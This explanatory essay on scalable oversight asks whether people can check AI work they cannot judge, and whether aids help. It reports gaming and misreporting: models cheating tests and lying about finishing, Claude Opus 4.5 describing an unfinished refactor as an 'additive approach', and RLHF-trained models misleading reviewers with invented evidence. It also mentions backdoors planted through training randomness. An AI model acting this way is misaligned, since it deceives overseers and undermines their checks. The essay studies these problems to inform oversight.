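# Can people check machine work they cannot judge, and do explanatory videos and stories help?

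## When the output is beyond the person who must approve it

Artificial intelligence systems now write software, prove theorems, analyse data and draft plans, and a person usually has to approve the result before anyone acts on it. Often that person could not have produced the work and cannot judge it directly. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, compares this to a student evaluating a teacher's solution. Most people can tell when a first-grader's mathematics is wrong, but few can do the same at doctoral level. Developers and researchers have tried to help by supplying explanations, videos or opposing arguments along with the work. Such help can make people's decisions more accurate, but it can also make people more confident in their decisions without changing them, and they cannot easily tell which has happened. The test is therefore whether people accept more right answers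 and fewer wrong ones, rather than whether they found the help useful.

The *reviewer* is the person who must accept or reject a machine's output. The *competence gap* is the difference between what judging an output directly requires and what the reviewer knows or has time to work out. *Checking* is finding out whether an output is right by any method, including methods that don't require understanding it. An *aid* is anything the reviewer gets besides the output to help judge it.

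Whether an output is beyond the person checking it depends on the person as well as the output. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) recruited people to answer hard questions with help from an unreliable AI model, and they needed participants who would do badly alone. In each of their two groups of five, one person working without the model scored far above the other four (84% against 57% on exam questions, 89% against 49% on questions about a story). The team excluded both high scorers from the results because they probably already had the knowledge or skill that the model was there to provide.

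### A clinic manager and a billing program

In this invented example, a clinic that stays open late asks an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, to write a program that turns the appointment book into patients' bills. The clinic's manager must approve the program, but she cannot code. Its one fault is that it calculates charges day by day, so an appointment from 11.40 p.m. to 12.20 a.m. appears under both dates and the patient pays twice. The bills look tidy, the totals add up, and almost every patient pays the right amount.

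The manager knows better than the agent what her patients owe, and she already knows that one visit means one charge. She could run the program on last month's appointments and compare the results with the bills her staff worked out by hand. That would be a genuine check, even though she wouldn't understand any of the code, but it would catch the fault only if an appointment last month ran past midnight.

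*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) deals with a situation like hers in "vibe coding", in which a user describes the software they want in ordinary language and a model builds it. The user lacks the expertise to review a large body of code, and implementation details easily get mixed up with what the user cares about, which is whether the software does what they wanted. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes, explicitly as opinion, that a reviewer who cannot judge every change to a program can still judge the decisions those changes must follow, because these are short, stable and far fewer. "One appointment, one charge" is such a decision. The proposal then needs a mechanical way to get from that sentence to the code, and it protects the patients only against faults that break a rule somebody thought to write down.

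### Knowing, understanding and trusting

If someone asks the manager why she approved the program, she might say that she knows it is right, that she understands how it works, or that she trusts the agent. People confuse these reasons, and an aid can give her one while seeming to give her another.

A person needs good grounds, from any source, to know that an output is right, but understanding why it is right requires a grasp of what makes it so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding notes that a person can know it is raining just by opening their eyes, with very little idea why. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* sets out a view, with roots in Aristotle, that someone who knows the coffee spilled comes to understand why by learning the cause. A manager who hears from a competent auditor that the program double-bills knows that it is faulty. If she also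 sees that it charges by date when it should charge by appointment, she can predict that it will get every overnight stay wrong too. Understanding is useful to a reviewer mainly because it carries over to cases nobody has tried.

Experts can know that a result is correct without understanding it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a 166-page proof about the equations that describe how fluids flow, together with a version in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believe the result because the Lean code compiled, but that those who read the paper had so far learned very little from it.

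The opposite confusion is more dangerous for a reviewer. A clear account of how the billing program is meant to work may give the manager a real understanding of the design, but the program may still not follow it. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "Epistemia" for when plausible language replaces evaluation, so that readers feel they have an answer without having judged it. This is a conceptual proposal, and experiments are needed to show how often it happens to reviewers.

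Trust concerns the source, so a reviewer who trusts an agent accepts its outputs without inspecting each one. This can be reasonable. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) treats the end time on a washing machine's display as a kind of testimony, and holds that relying on a machine is legitimate when the user knows what it can and cannot do. According to *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), deferring to a system is rational when it has demonstrated its reliability, suits the domain and is open about its limits. It is sensible to withhold trust when those conditions fail. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) goes further, requiring that the user be able in practice to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an output.

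These last two accounts lead to different conclusions about the clinic. If the user must be able to inspect the basis of an output, the manager can hardly ever justifiably rely on code, however good the agent's record, whereas she can if a good record is enough. A record seems sufficient for the washing machine, which does the same job every week and whose owner notices when it is late. It is less useful for a new billing program. The manager can estimate from the agent's past work how often its programs are faulty, but she needs checking to find out whether this one is.

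Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that approving AI-written work without comprehending it is "meaningless". They want independent auditors to question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who would have to explain it without help from an AI. If they failed, releases that depend on the work would stop until they could explain it. "Meaningless" goes too far as a claim about whether an output is right, as the fluid-flow proof shows. It is more convincing as a claim about responsibility, because whoever has to repair a system or answer for its failures needs to know more than whether the work is correct. The proposal is also milder than that word suggests, because it requires deep understanding of a contribution's design, its code and the process behind it, but not of the inner workings of trained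 models, which nobody in the field can yet explain. No AI company has tried the audits.

### Where the gap comes from

A competence gap can arise because the reviewer lacks expertise, has too little time for the volume of work, or faces output that no living expert can follow. In each case, it helps to ask what would close the gap.

When a reviewer lacks the expertise to judge an output, a specialist could judge it instead. Bowman and colleagues tested this situation in one of their two tasks, which used multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice exams, many of them requiring specialised knowledge that most people lack. In an experiment the right answers are on file. Elsewhere the reviewer may have no specialist to ask, since, as Huyen points out, people often turn to AI because human experts cost too much, take too long or are out of reach. A reviewer without one tends to judge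 the work by how it looks. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers as well and would emphasise the wrong things, which gave readers some warning, but that "AI has broken that signal."

A lack of time can also keep people from checking work properly, even if they are experts. In the other task in the 2022 experiment, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words. Any educated adult could follow the story, but reading it properly takes 15 to 30 minutes. Book summaries pose the same difficulty. Anyone can reject a summary that is gibberish, but checking a coherent one may require reading the book.

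Bodkin and colleagues think that volume will overwhelm human oversight long before machines produce work beyond expert understanding, and they looked for signs of this in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor rose by 183%. People other than the author still reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use, as before. But the number of review comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of its 2024 level for those changes, and to 36% for changes with detectable AI use. Among accounts that submit changes in bulk through automation, the share of changes reviewed fell below 30%. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since routine code may need fewer of them, and the researchers call the decline only suggestive. The figures are nonetheless consistent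 with people continuing to approve changes while looking less closely at each line.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes agents that act faster and in greater volume than the legally responsible human can oversee. It finds that this mismatch strains accountability even when one person oversees one agent. It also reports a finding by Zhu and colleagues that human oversight scales worst for tasks that are easy to perform and hard to verify.

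A specialist or a longer deadline would not help if no living expert can follow the output. Clear cases are still rare and come mostly from mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude, that consists of about 17 million lines of code.

The clinic manager mainly lacks expertise. A hired programmer might find the midnight fault in an afternoon, but would run short of time if the agent rewrote the program every night. How much an aid can help depends on whether expertise or time is lacking. Teaching the manager to follow the code builds her expertise but takes up her time, whereas a summary saves time but gives her one more thing to check. If nobody can follow the output, an aid meant to help people understand it can do little until someone finds a simpler version,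 so checking has to rely on other means.

### Approval as a training signal

Research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors is called *scalable oversight*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) first used the term for a narrower problem, in which the designer can evaluate a system's behaviour properly but evaluating it often is impractical. Bowman and colleagues define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, so supervisors may lack ability as well as time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for techniques by which less capable systems oversee more capable ones, so the overseer need not be human.

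Much of this research is about training, because developers use human approval to shape systems before anyone uses them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what those people preferred. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that current methods of this kind rely on people evaluating outputs, and raises the question of what happens once people can no longer understand the outputs.

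Amodei and colleagues work through a simpler case, a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its reward would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the developer uses a quicker measure, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that pushes the mess under the rug does well on both. They suggest combining many quick evaluations with a few careful ones. The robot then has a reason not to hide the mess, because doing so would break the link between the quick measure and the reward that counts.

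That remedy assumes that careful evaluation would find the mess. Raters who, like the clinic manager, cannot read code might score billing programs on sample bills, none of which crosses midnight. The faulty program would then earn the same score as a sound one, or a higher score if its bills looked neater. Spending more hours on the same samples would not change the scores. Training on such scores rewards whatever the raters miss, and it could teach a model to be convincing where it is wrong. An aid that raises approval without raising accuracy would therefore do damage during training as well as at the clinic.

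### What a reviewer can be given

Aids differ in what they show the reviewer. A written explanation gives the manager reasons to believe that the program bills correctly. It is one-sided if it argues only for approval and two-sided if it also gives the case against. A narrative explanation presents the reasons as a connected account, such as one that follows a single patient from booking to bill. An explanatory video teaches her something about the subject or the program, such as how billing software handles dates. A recording, which may be a video or a written log, shows her what the agent did while it built and tested the program. Developers can also use a simulation to film what a system would do in a situation it has not yet encountered, such as a night with three late appointments. A critic, human or machine, provides counter-arguments by looking for reasons to reject the program. In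 an arrangement called debate, two systems argue opposite sides and a person judges between them. A formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, lets a small piece of software check step by step that the program produces exactly one charge for every appointment.

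## Is checking easier than producing?

All of these aids rest on the assumption that judging work is easier than doing it. If judging were just as hard, only someone who could have written the billing program could judge it, however good the explanation. Jan Leike, who has worked on supervising AI systems at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, has defended this assumption since 2022, most fully in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He is mainly concerned with alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, but he thinks the principle holds much more widely.

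### The argument step by step

In a recorded talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike started from a limit. The tasks that AI systems can do keep getting harder, while the tasks that people can reliably evaluate do not, so at some point training on human ratings should stop working. His argument for getting past that point goes roughly like this:

1. For most tasks that matter, evaluating an output is easier than producing it.
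2. People can therefore judge some work that they could not have done.
3. Where they cannot judge it alone, an AI assistant can point out possible flaws, and confirming a flaw is easier than finding one.
4. People can train the assistant, because they can evaluate the flaws it reports. It then helps them evaluate harder work, including the work of a more capable assistant.
5. The process doesn't have to reach every task. It only has to reach alignment research at about the level of the best human researchers, and AI systems can then help with the problems that remain.

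Leike imagines tasks sorted into levels. People can evaluate level-one tasks on their own, level-two tasks with the help of an assistant they trained only on level-one tasks, and so on. A large program might be at level two, since people would miss many of its bugs but could confirm each one the assistant reported.

This works only if the assistant reports the flaws that matter. People who confirm three reported bugs can still overlook a fourth that the assistant missed or withheld. Leike also admits that people may not know which level a task is on, and therefore whether they can trust the assistant. A model might be better at identifying the level, and disregard what people want on tasks it identifies as too hard for them to check.

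### Puzzles, phones and peer review

The strongest support for step 1 comes from puzzles with short, checkable answers. Suppose there are a hundred switches and a list of rules such as "switch 4 is on or switch 61 is off". Finding a setting that satisfies every rule could mean searching through about 10^30 combinations, but anyone can check a proposed setting by going down the list. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are not in P, which would make solving harder than checking for a large class of problems.

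The advantage disappears when the claim is that *no* setting works, because nobody knows a general way to give a proof of that claim that is short enough to check quickly. Similarly, the clinic can prove that the program has a fault by finding one bad bill, but it can't prove that the program has no faults by finding one good bill.

Leike gives two exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some data is an encrypted picture of a dog. A member of his audience answered with the example of digital signatures, which are very hard to produce without a secret key but can be verified by anyone. Handwritten and digital signatures do the same job, but cryptographers designed digital ones so that people could check them.

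Leike points out that spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well, and that buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. He contrasts phones with nutritional supplements, which often lack the ingredients on the label. Buyers notice a phone's battery life in ordinary use, but testing a supplement takes laboratory equipment. Most buyers can only go by how they feel after taking it, which may not reveal a missing ingredient. Supplements are no harder to make than phones, so the difficulty of making a product doesn't determine whether buyers can judge it.

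For academic research, Leike uses an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total. The committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is some evidence that reviewers detect real differences between papers, though two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree and be wrong, because both can miss the same flaw. And most of the reviewers are researchers who write such papers themselves. The experiment therefore suggests that checking research takes less time than producing it, but gives little evidence about whether it takes less ability, as Leike's step 2 requires.

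### The program that halts

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave an example in which producing is easy but checking is impossible in general. Anyone who can program can write a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But no method can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

One reply in the discussion that followed was that a reviewer doesn't have to decide about every program, because she can reject the one in front of her. Suppose she asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches the theorems of arithmetic for a contradiction. She can't tell whether it will ever stop, so she sends it back and asks for something plainer. Similarly, someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall would need special instruments to check a pile of 6.0000001 inches, but can ask for a taller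 one. Many websites likewise don't let users post raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to verify that it's harmless. They accept a more limited format instead.

This seems a good answer to the halting example, but a reviewer who rejects whatever is unclear will also reject some correct outputs, which lowers her correct acceptance rate. Leike accepts this tradeoff. He imagines a model writing code that relies on the model's "intuition" that some large number is prime, for which it can give no evidence. He thinks people should reject the code, even though the intuition may be correct and they may have to use something slower.

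However, rejecting unclear work does not protect against work that looks clear but is wrong. For example, a program might seem certain to halt but contain a subtle trick that makes it run forever on one particular input. A defender of Wentworth's example argued that checking is likely to be harder than producing when someone is trying to get a fault past the reviewer, because a checking method has to work on whatever it is given.

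The optimists granted that an attacker can hide a fault in one place while the reviewer has to look everywhere. But they argued that someone else, perhaps another AI system, could point out the fault, and the reviewer would then see it. They asked for an example of a security hole that people could not recognise even after being shown it. The other side replied that nobody would notice such examples if they existed, so not having seen any is weak evidence that there are none. Another participant objected that however many problems you find and fix, you still don't know that the code does what you want.

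That last objection seems right. The optimists have a good case that people can confirm a particular fault, but approving a program means accepting that it has no serious faults.

### Easier, but easy enough?

Leike's examples support the principle that checking an output takes less ability than producing it. But checking can still take more ability than a particular reviewer has, so the principle doesn't guarantee that she can check the output.

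Suppose a programmer would need two weeks to write the clinic's billing program and an afternoon to review it. Checking is then about twenty times quicker than producing, but that doesn't help the manager, who can't read code and couldn't review the program even in a year. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith likewise suspects that a giant team of ordinary online workers would fail to evaluate new research in string theory, even if somebody broke the task into many small parts and AI systems debated the relevant points in front of them.

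The manager can do some checks herself, but they answer narrower questions. Suppose one appointment in a thousand runs past midnight and so reveals the fault. If she works out 50 randomly chosen bills by hand and compares them with the program's, she has about a 5% chance of finding it. With 600 bills the chance is 45%, and for 95% she needs about 3,000. If somebody tells her to try an appointment from 11.40 p.m. to 12.20 a.m., she needs only one bill.

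A good critic can be as useful as thousands of test cases to a manager who cannot code. But if the critic reports no faults, she doesn't know whether the program is sound or the critic has missed something. She would need to know what share of real faults the critic finds.

### Work selected for looking right

In most of Leike's examples, people were trying to do the work well. He warns that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to evaluate, and describes a way to plant a hidden weakness in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in training it. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would see nothing wrong with the code. He is also unsure how much easier it is to evaluate code than to write it when the reviewer can't risk running it. Rewriting the code from scratch might sometimes be easier than finding a hidden flaw, but a reviewer who couldn't have written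 the code doesn't have that option.

A similar problem can arise even if an AI system intends no harm. In the online discussion of Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one critic pointed out that selecting for proposals that look good to a reviewer also selects for proposals that fool the reviewer. Another commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose 2^200 possible texts look like promising alignment proposals, and only 2^100 of them are correct. A system that picked at random from the promising ones would find a correct one about once in 10^30 attempts. Even if five years of expert study cut the promising ones to 2^150, nearly all of those would still be wrong.

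One person replied that the same count applies to proposals by people, who plainly do better than chance. Authors don't pick texts at random, so the result depends on whether a given author finds it easier to fool the reviewer or to do good work. The person who replied thought that fooling people is easier when the review is short, but that good work quickly becomes easier when the review is long and includes well-informed critics. This argument is more persuasive than the count, but its conclusion depends on how good the review is.

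Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, even a human researcher who found a solution could not convince anyone else. One participant thought people were more likely to be convinced by a bad proposal than to reject a good one, because they accept informal arguments too easily.

Leike thought people without help would probably accept some bad proposals. He worried less about their rejecting good ones, since more computing power can produce others. He relied on a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance can evaluate proposals better than people with AI assistance can produce them. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), he reported a test of whether AI-written critiques helped people spot faulty code, and summed up the result as a resounding "maybe". In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he was more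 optimistic about alignment than ever, partly because people could still read and understand what models produced. But he wrote that supervising models whose actions people can't understand was still an unsolved problem, and that his team had spent much of 2025 working on hard tasks without clear answers and made little progress.

### Judging the process as well as the work

Carlsmith distinguishes *output-focused* evaluation, which examines the work itself, from *process-focused* evaluation, which examines how the work was produced. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics or look into the professors who wrote it. Most real evaluation combines the two. People evaluating a colleague's research, for example, often have good evidence that the colleague was honestly trying to get things right. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI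 system, so evaluators have to rely more on the output.

For AI systems, Carlsmith treats process-focused evaluation mainly as a problem of generalisation. People can check a system's work in some areas and want to know whether it will do as well in areas where they can't. They can study how its behaviour changes from one kind of task to another, or look inside the system for signs of what it is trying to do. The clinic manager might learn that specialists had checked fifty of the agent's billing programs and found no faults. If all fifty were for clinics that close at six, she would still know very little about how the agent's programs work at midnight. A system that behaved well only to win people's trust would make this evidence worthless, so Carlsmith gives special importance to detecting such systems.

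He also thinks some kinds of research are much easier to evaluate than others. The easiest kind aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In ordinary empirical science, people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test an interpretation by making new predictions. Mathematics and logic help too. The hardest kind is conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where people can only think and argue, and disagreements last. Alignment research includes all three kinds.

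Carlsmith would automate the empirical part first, then use it to test and improve methods for evaluating the conceptual part. This order is sensible, but it works only if methods that succeed where the answers are known also succeed where they aren't. He acknowledges that the experiments may show that even the best ways of helping people evaluate AI work don't help much.

### Errors that would go undetected

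Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute are more worried. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AI agents doing the research is trying to deceive anyone.

The concern is with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. Many tasks without a clear standard are easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. It is much harder to say how far a model's honesty in a test predicts its behaviour after release. Anyone assessing the model's safety has to make many such judgements and combine them.

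They give four reasons why errors would be harder to detect in automated alignment research than in research by people. First, training on human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Second, agents may make mistakes that people wouldn't make and so don't look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested for scheming. Third, some solutions may depend on arguments that people can't follow. Fourth, agents that share training data, training methods and weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) may all make the same mistake.

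Shared mistakes matter because people are usually reassured when many studies agree. Suppose ten papers conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If their errors all come from one shared assumption, that chance is 20%. A reviewer could check every paper carefully and still miss the assumption. The same problem affects Leike's levels, because splitting a judgement into easier parts helps only if someone can combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods have no good way to do this when the uncertainties are connected.

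In most fields, later work exposes earlier mistakes, but in alignment people might discover a mistake only after releasing a dangerous system. This is the most distinctive part of the argument, and it applies less strongly to ordinary work. If a clinic charges patients twice, for example, they will complain and the clinic can refund them.

The paper makes an argument and does not measure how many errors reviewers would miss. It does report that current models sometimes claim success falsely. On impossible programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, but they expect this to change as people give agents work that is harder to verify.

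### What a checkable output needs

Checking an output can be harder than producing it, but evidence from the producer can make checking easier. For example, it is easy to make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes. A reviewer who receives only the product would have to factor it to check this, which may be beyond her. If she also receives the two primes, she can multiply them herself and quickly test that each is prime.

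A reviewer who is less able than an output's maker can check the output only if it comes with evidence of that kind, in steps that are each within her ability and few enough for the time she has. It must also be impossible to produce evidence that looks just as good for a wrong output. Neat bills fail this test because the faulty program prints them too. The evidence has to support the claim she is approving, and she has to understand that claim. Last month's bills are good evidence about last month, but to approve the program for every future appointment, she needs something that covers every appointment, as a proof in Lean could, or some way to catch mistakes before they do much harm.

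The clinic manager could get the latter without reading any code. Each night, before the bills go out, she could compare the number of charges with the number of appointments. If there are 213 charges for 212 appointments, she knows something is wrong and can hold the bills until somebody finds the error. This check would catch the midnight fault the first time it occurred, but it wouldn't catch a program that charged each patient once for the wrong amount.

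## What reviewers catch and miss without help

The nightly count of charges catches the midnight fault because it checks for the mistake the program makes. Reviewers without help have to work out what to check for, and recent evidence suggests they fail most often at this step. Most of them check the work, but many check the wrong thing and then feel about as sure as the people who checked the right one.

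### Six small programs

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew at least basic Python each worked on six short programming tasks. A coding agent wrote the code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit it, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Before they could move on, the code had to pass automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. Participants were told that these checks covered only basic functions.

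The researchers chose the agent's programs in advance. For each participant, two of the six programs were correct. Two had a blatant defect, which made the checks fail and brought up a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a *silent defect*, meaning the program passed the checks but broke one requirement in the task description.

| Task | Silent defect | Defects fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
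|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Joins back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
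| Merge duplicate class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. They left the other 43 unfixed, including four that they recognised but failed to repair.

Without any aid, people fixed the refund defect 75% of the time and the back-to-back defect 8% of the time, so an aid tested only on refunds could look excellent even if it changed nobody's judgement. A fair test has to give the same defects to people with and without the aid.

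### Feeling careful and being careful

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "oversight". *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, which the researchers measured by asking them to rate their confidence and thoroughness. *Behavioural oversight* is what people visibly did, such as reading the code, going back to the requirements or running tests. *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the defect.

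Participants' confidence had almost no relation to their effectiveness. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent defect in place. They were slightly more confident about the class times, where one person in 12 fixed the defect, than about the tags, where half did. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their programs had done, but average confidence on silent defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

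Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing the same person's work on different tasks. Sixteen participants fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. Someone who always gives high ratings was not necessarily more thorough than someone who always gives low ones.

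It is also hard to tell who is checking well by monitoring them. Participants who fixed a defect typed and moved the cursor at about the same rate as those who missed it. They spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took nearly twice as long (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though they presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the two groups.

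### Where the checking went wrong

The refund defect shows how someone can check a program and still miss its fault. Rerunning the supplied example gives the right answer, and so does a sensible test with a cancelled charge. To find the defect, a reviewer has to enter a charge and a refund of the same amount and notice that the balance should be zero but isn't.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in all 71 cases. In six, participants relied on the required checks alone. In 23, they added only a general check, such as asking the agent to "check" its work. In five, they tested a real risk, but not the one that mattered. In two, they fixed the defect without a test that exposed it. In the remaining 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised it in 30 of those 35 cases and repaired it in 26.

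So in almost half of all cases, nobody produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault, but people who had it usually understood it. This gives limited support to Leike's claim that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, because people who thought of the right test may also have been better at reading the result. Still, it suggests that an aid that pointed to the right test would have helped more often than one that explained its result.

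Participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. About 92% did extra checking in both rounds, but they recognised far more of the defects in the second. One participant said that learning of a failure made them suspect a trap in the questions. Practice may also explain some of the improvement.

A visible failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The researchers treat the result as suggestive because only six people saw the correct program in between.

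### Why good developers take shortcuts

The experiment used small exercises with nothing at stake, and one participant said they would have checked more if the task had been serious. Professional developers have more at stake, but also far more to read. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them at the researchers' own company (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Few watched an agent while it worked. Most agreed on a plan with it beforehand and reviewed the result afterwards, and they had ways to shorten that review.

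One was to treat the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do. A plan is much quicker to read than the code, and developers who helped write it know what it should contain. It also directs their attention to decisions about what the software should do, which they can judge well. But approving the plan helps them check the code only if the agent followed it.

Many also took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Tests are easy to repeat, and a failed test shows where to look. One developer argued, correctly, that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designers wanted. That guarantee is very hard to get. For the clinic, somebody would have to think of every unusual case, such as an appointment that runs past midnight, and test it.

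Developers also skimmed the code, the agent's summary and its stated reasons for signs of trouble. Skimming can reveal a missing file or a function that doesn't belong, but it is much less likely to reveal the back-to-back defect in the Python experiment, where the program used "<=" instead of "<".

Finally, some developers trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the answers are right, but Bowkis and colleagues warned, writing about automated research, that systems built in similar ways may make the same mistake.

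Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations to the work, which seems fair. The developers found an agent's code slower to review than their own, and there was a lot of it. Whenever they asked for a correction, the agent might change something elsewhere, so they had to review everything again. Some also varied their effort with the stakes. One read every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Interviews can't show how often the shortcuts let faults through, though.

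*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes a case in which a researcher asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to reorganise a program so that it could be interrupted while running. The model wrote a plan to convert the code and test it. It then added new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. Someone who read the plan, saw the tests pass and skimmed the report would have had no reason to object.

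### Signs that stand in for quality

Plans and passing tests are among the signs people use when they can't, or don't, judge the work itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as evidence that an answer was accurate. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds a confident tone and a well-organised layout, and argues that such features lead people to overestimate a model's reliability.

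Tao complains that AI has made bad writing a less reliable sign of bad work, and the same problem affects citations. A person who cites a court case has usually found it first, but a language model can produce a citation without finding the case. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a brief containing six court cases that a model had made up.

Unlike fluency, a citation gives the reader something to look up. Looking for the six cases would have exposed the problem without the reader having to judge the legal argument. A citation that nobody looks up is little better evidence than a confident tone. Similarly, passing a set of tests is good evidence about the situations they cover, provided that the reviewer knows what those situations are. In the Python experiment, participants could not see what the checks tested.

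### When training rewards the signs

If people approve work because of such signs, training a model on their approval can teach it to produce the signs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The experiment used small models, and later work has cast doubt on part of it, but its design shows clearly how the problem could arise.

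The researchers used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then judged each model's outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. For the story questions, 35 reviewers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run tests.

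Collecting enough human ratings for training costs too much, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For the story questions, they trained a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output. They trained one version on judgements of arguments about such stories and another on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they observed that reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests. They then rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, whether or not the program was correct.

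| Task and training signal | Reviewers' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs, but the share that were correct barely rose. In the first row, reviewers then did worse than random guessing. The models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and passed the tests reviewers wrote.

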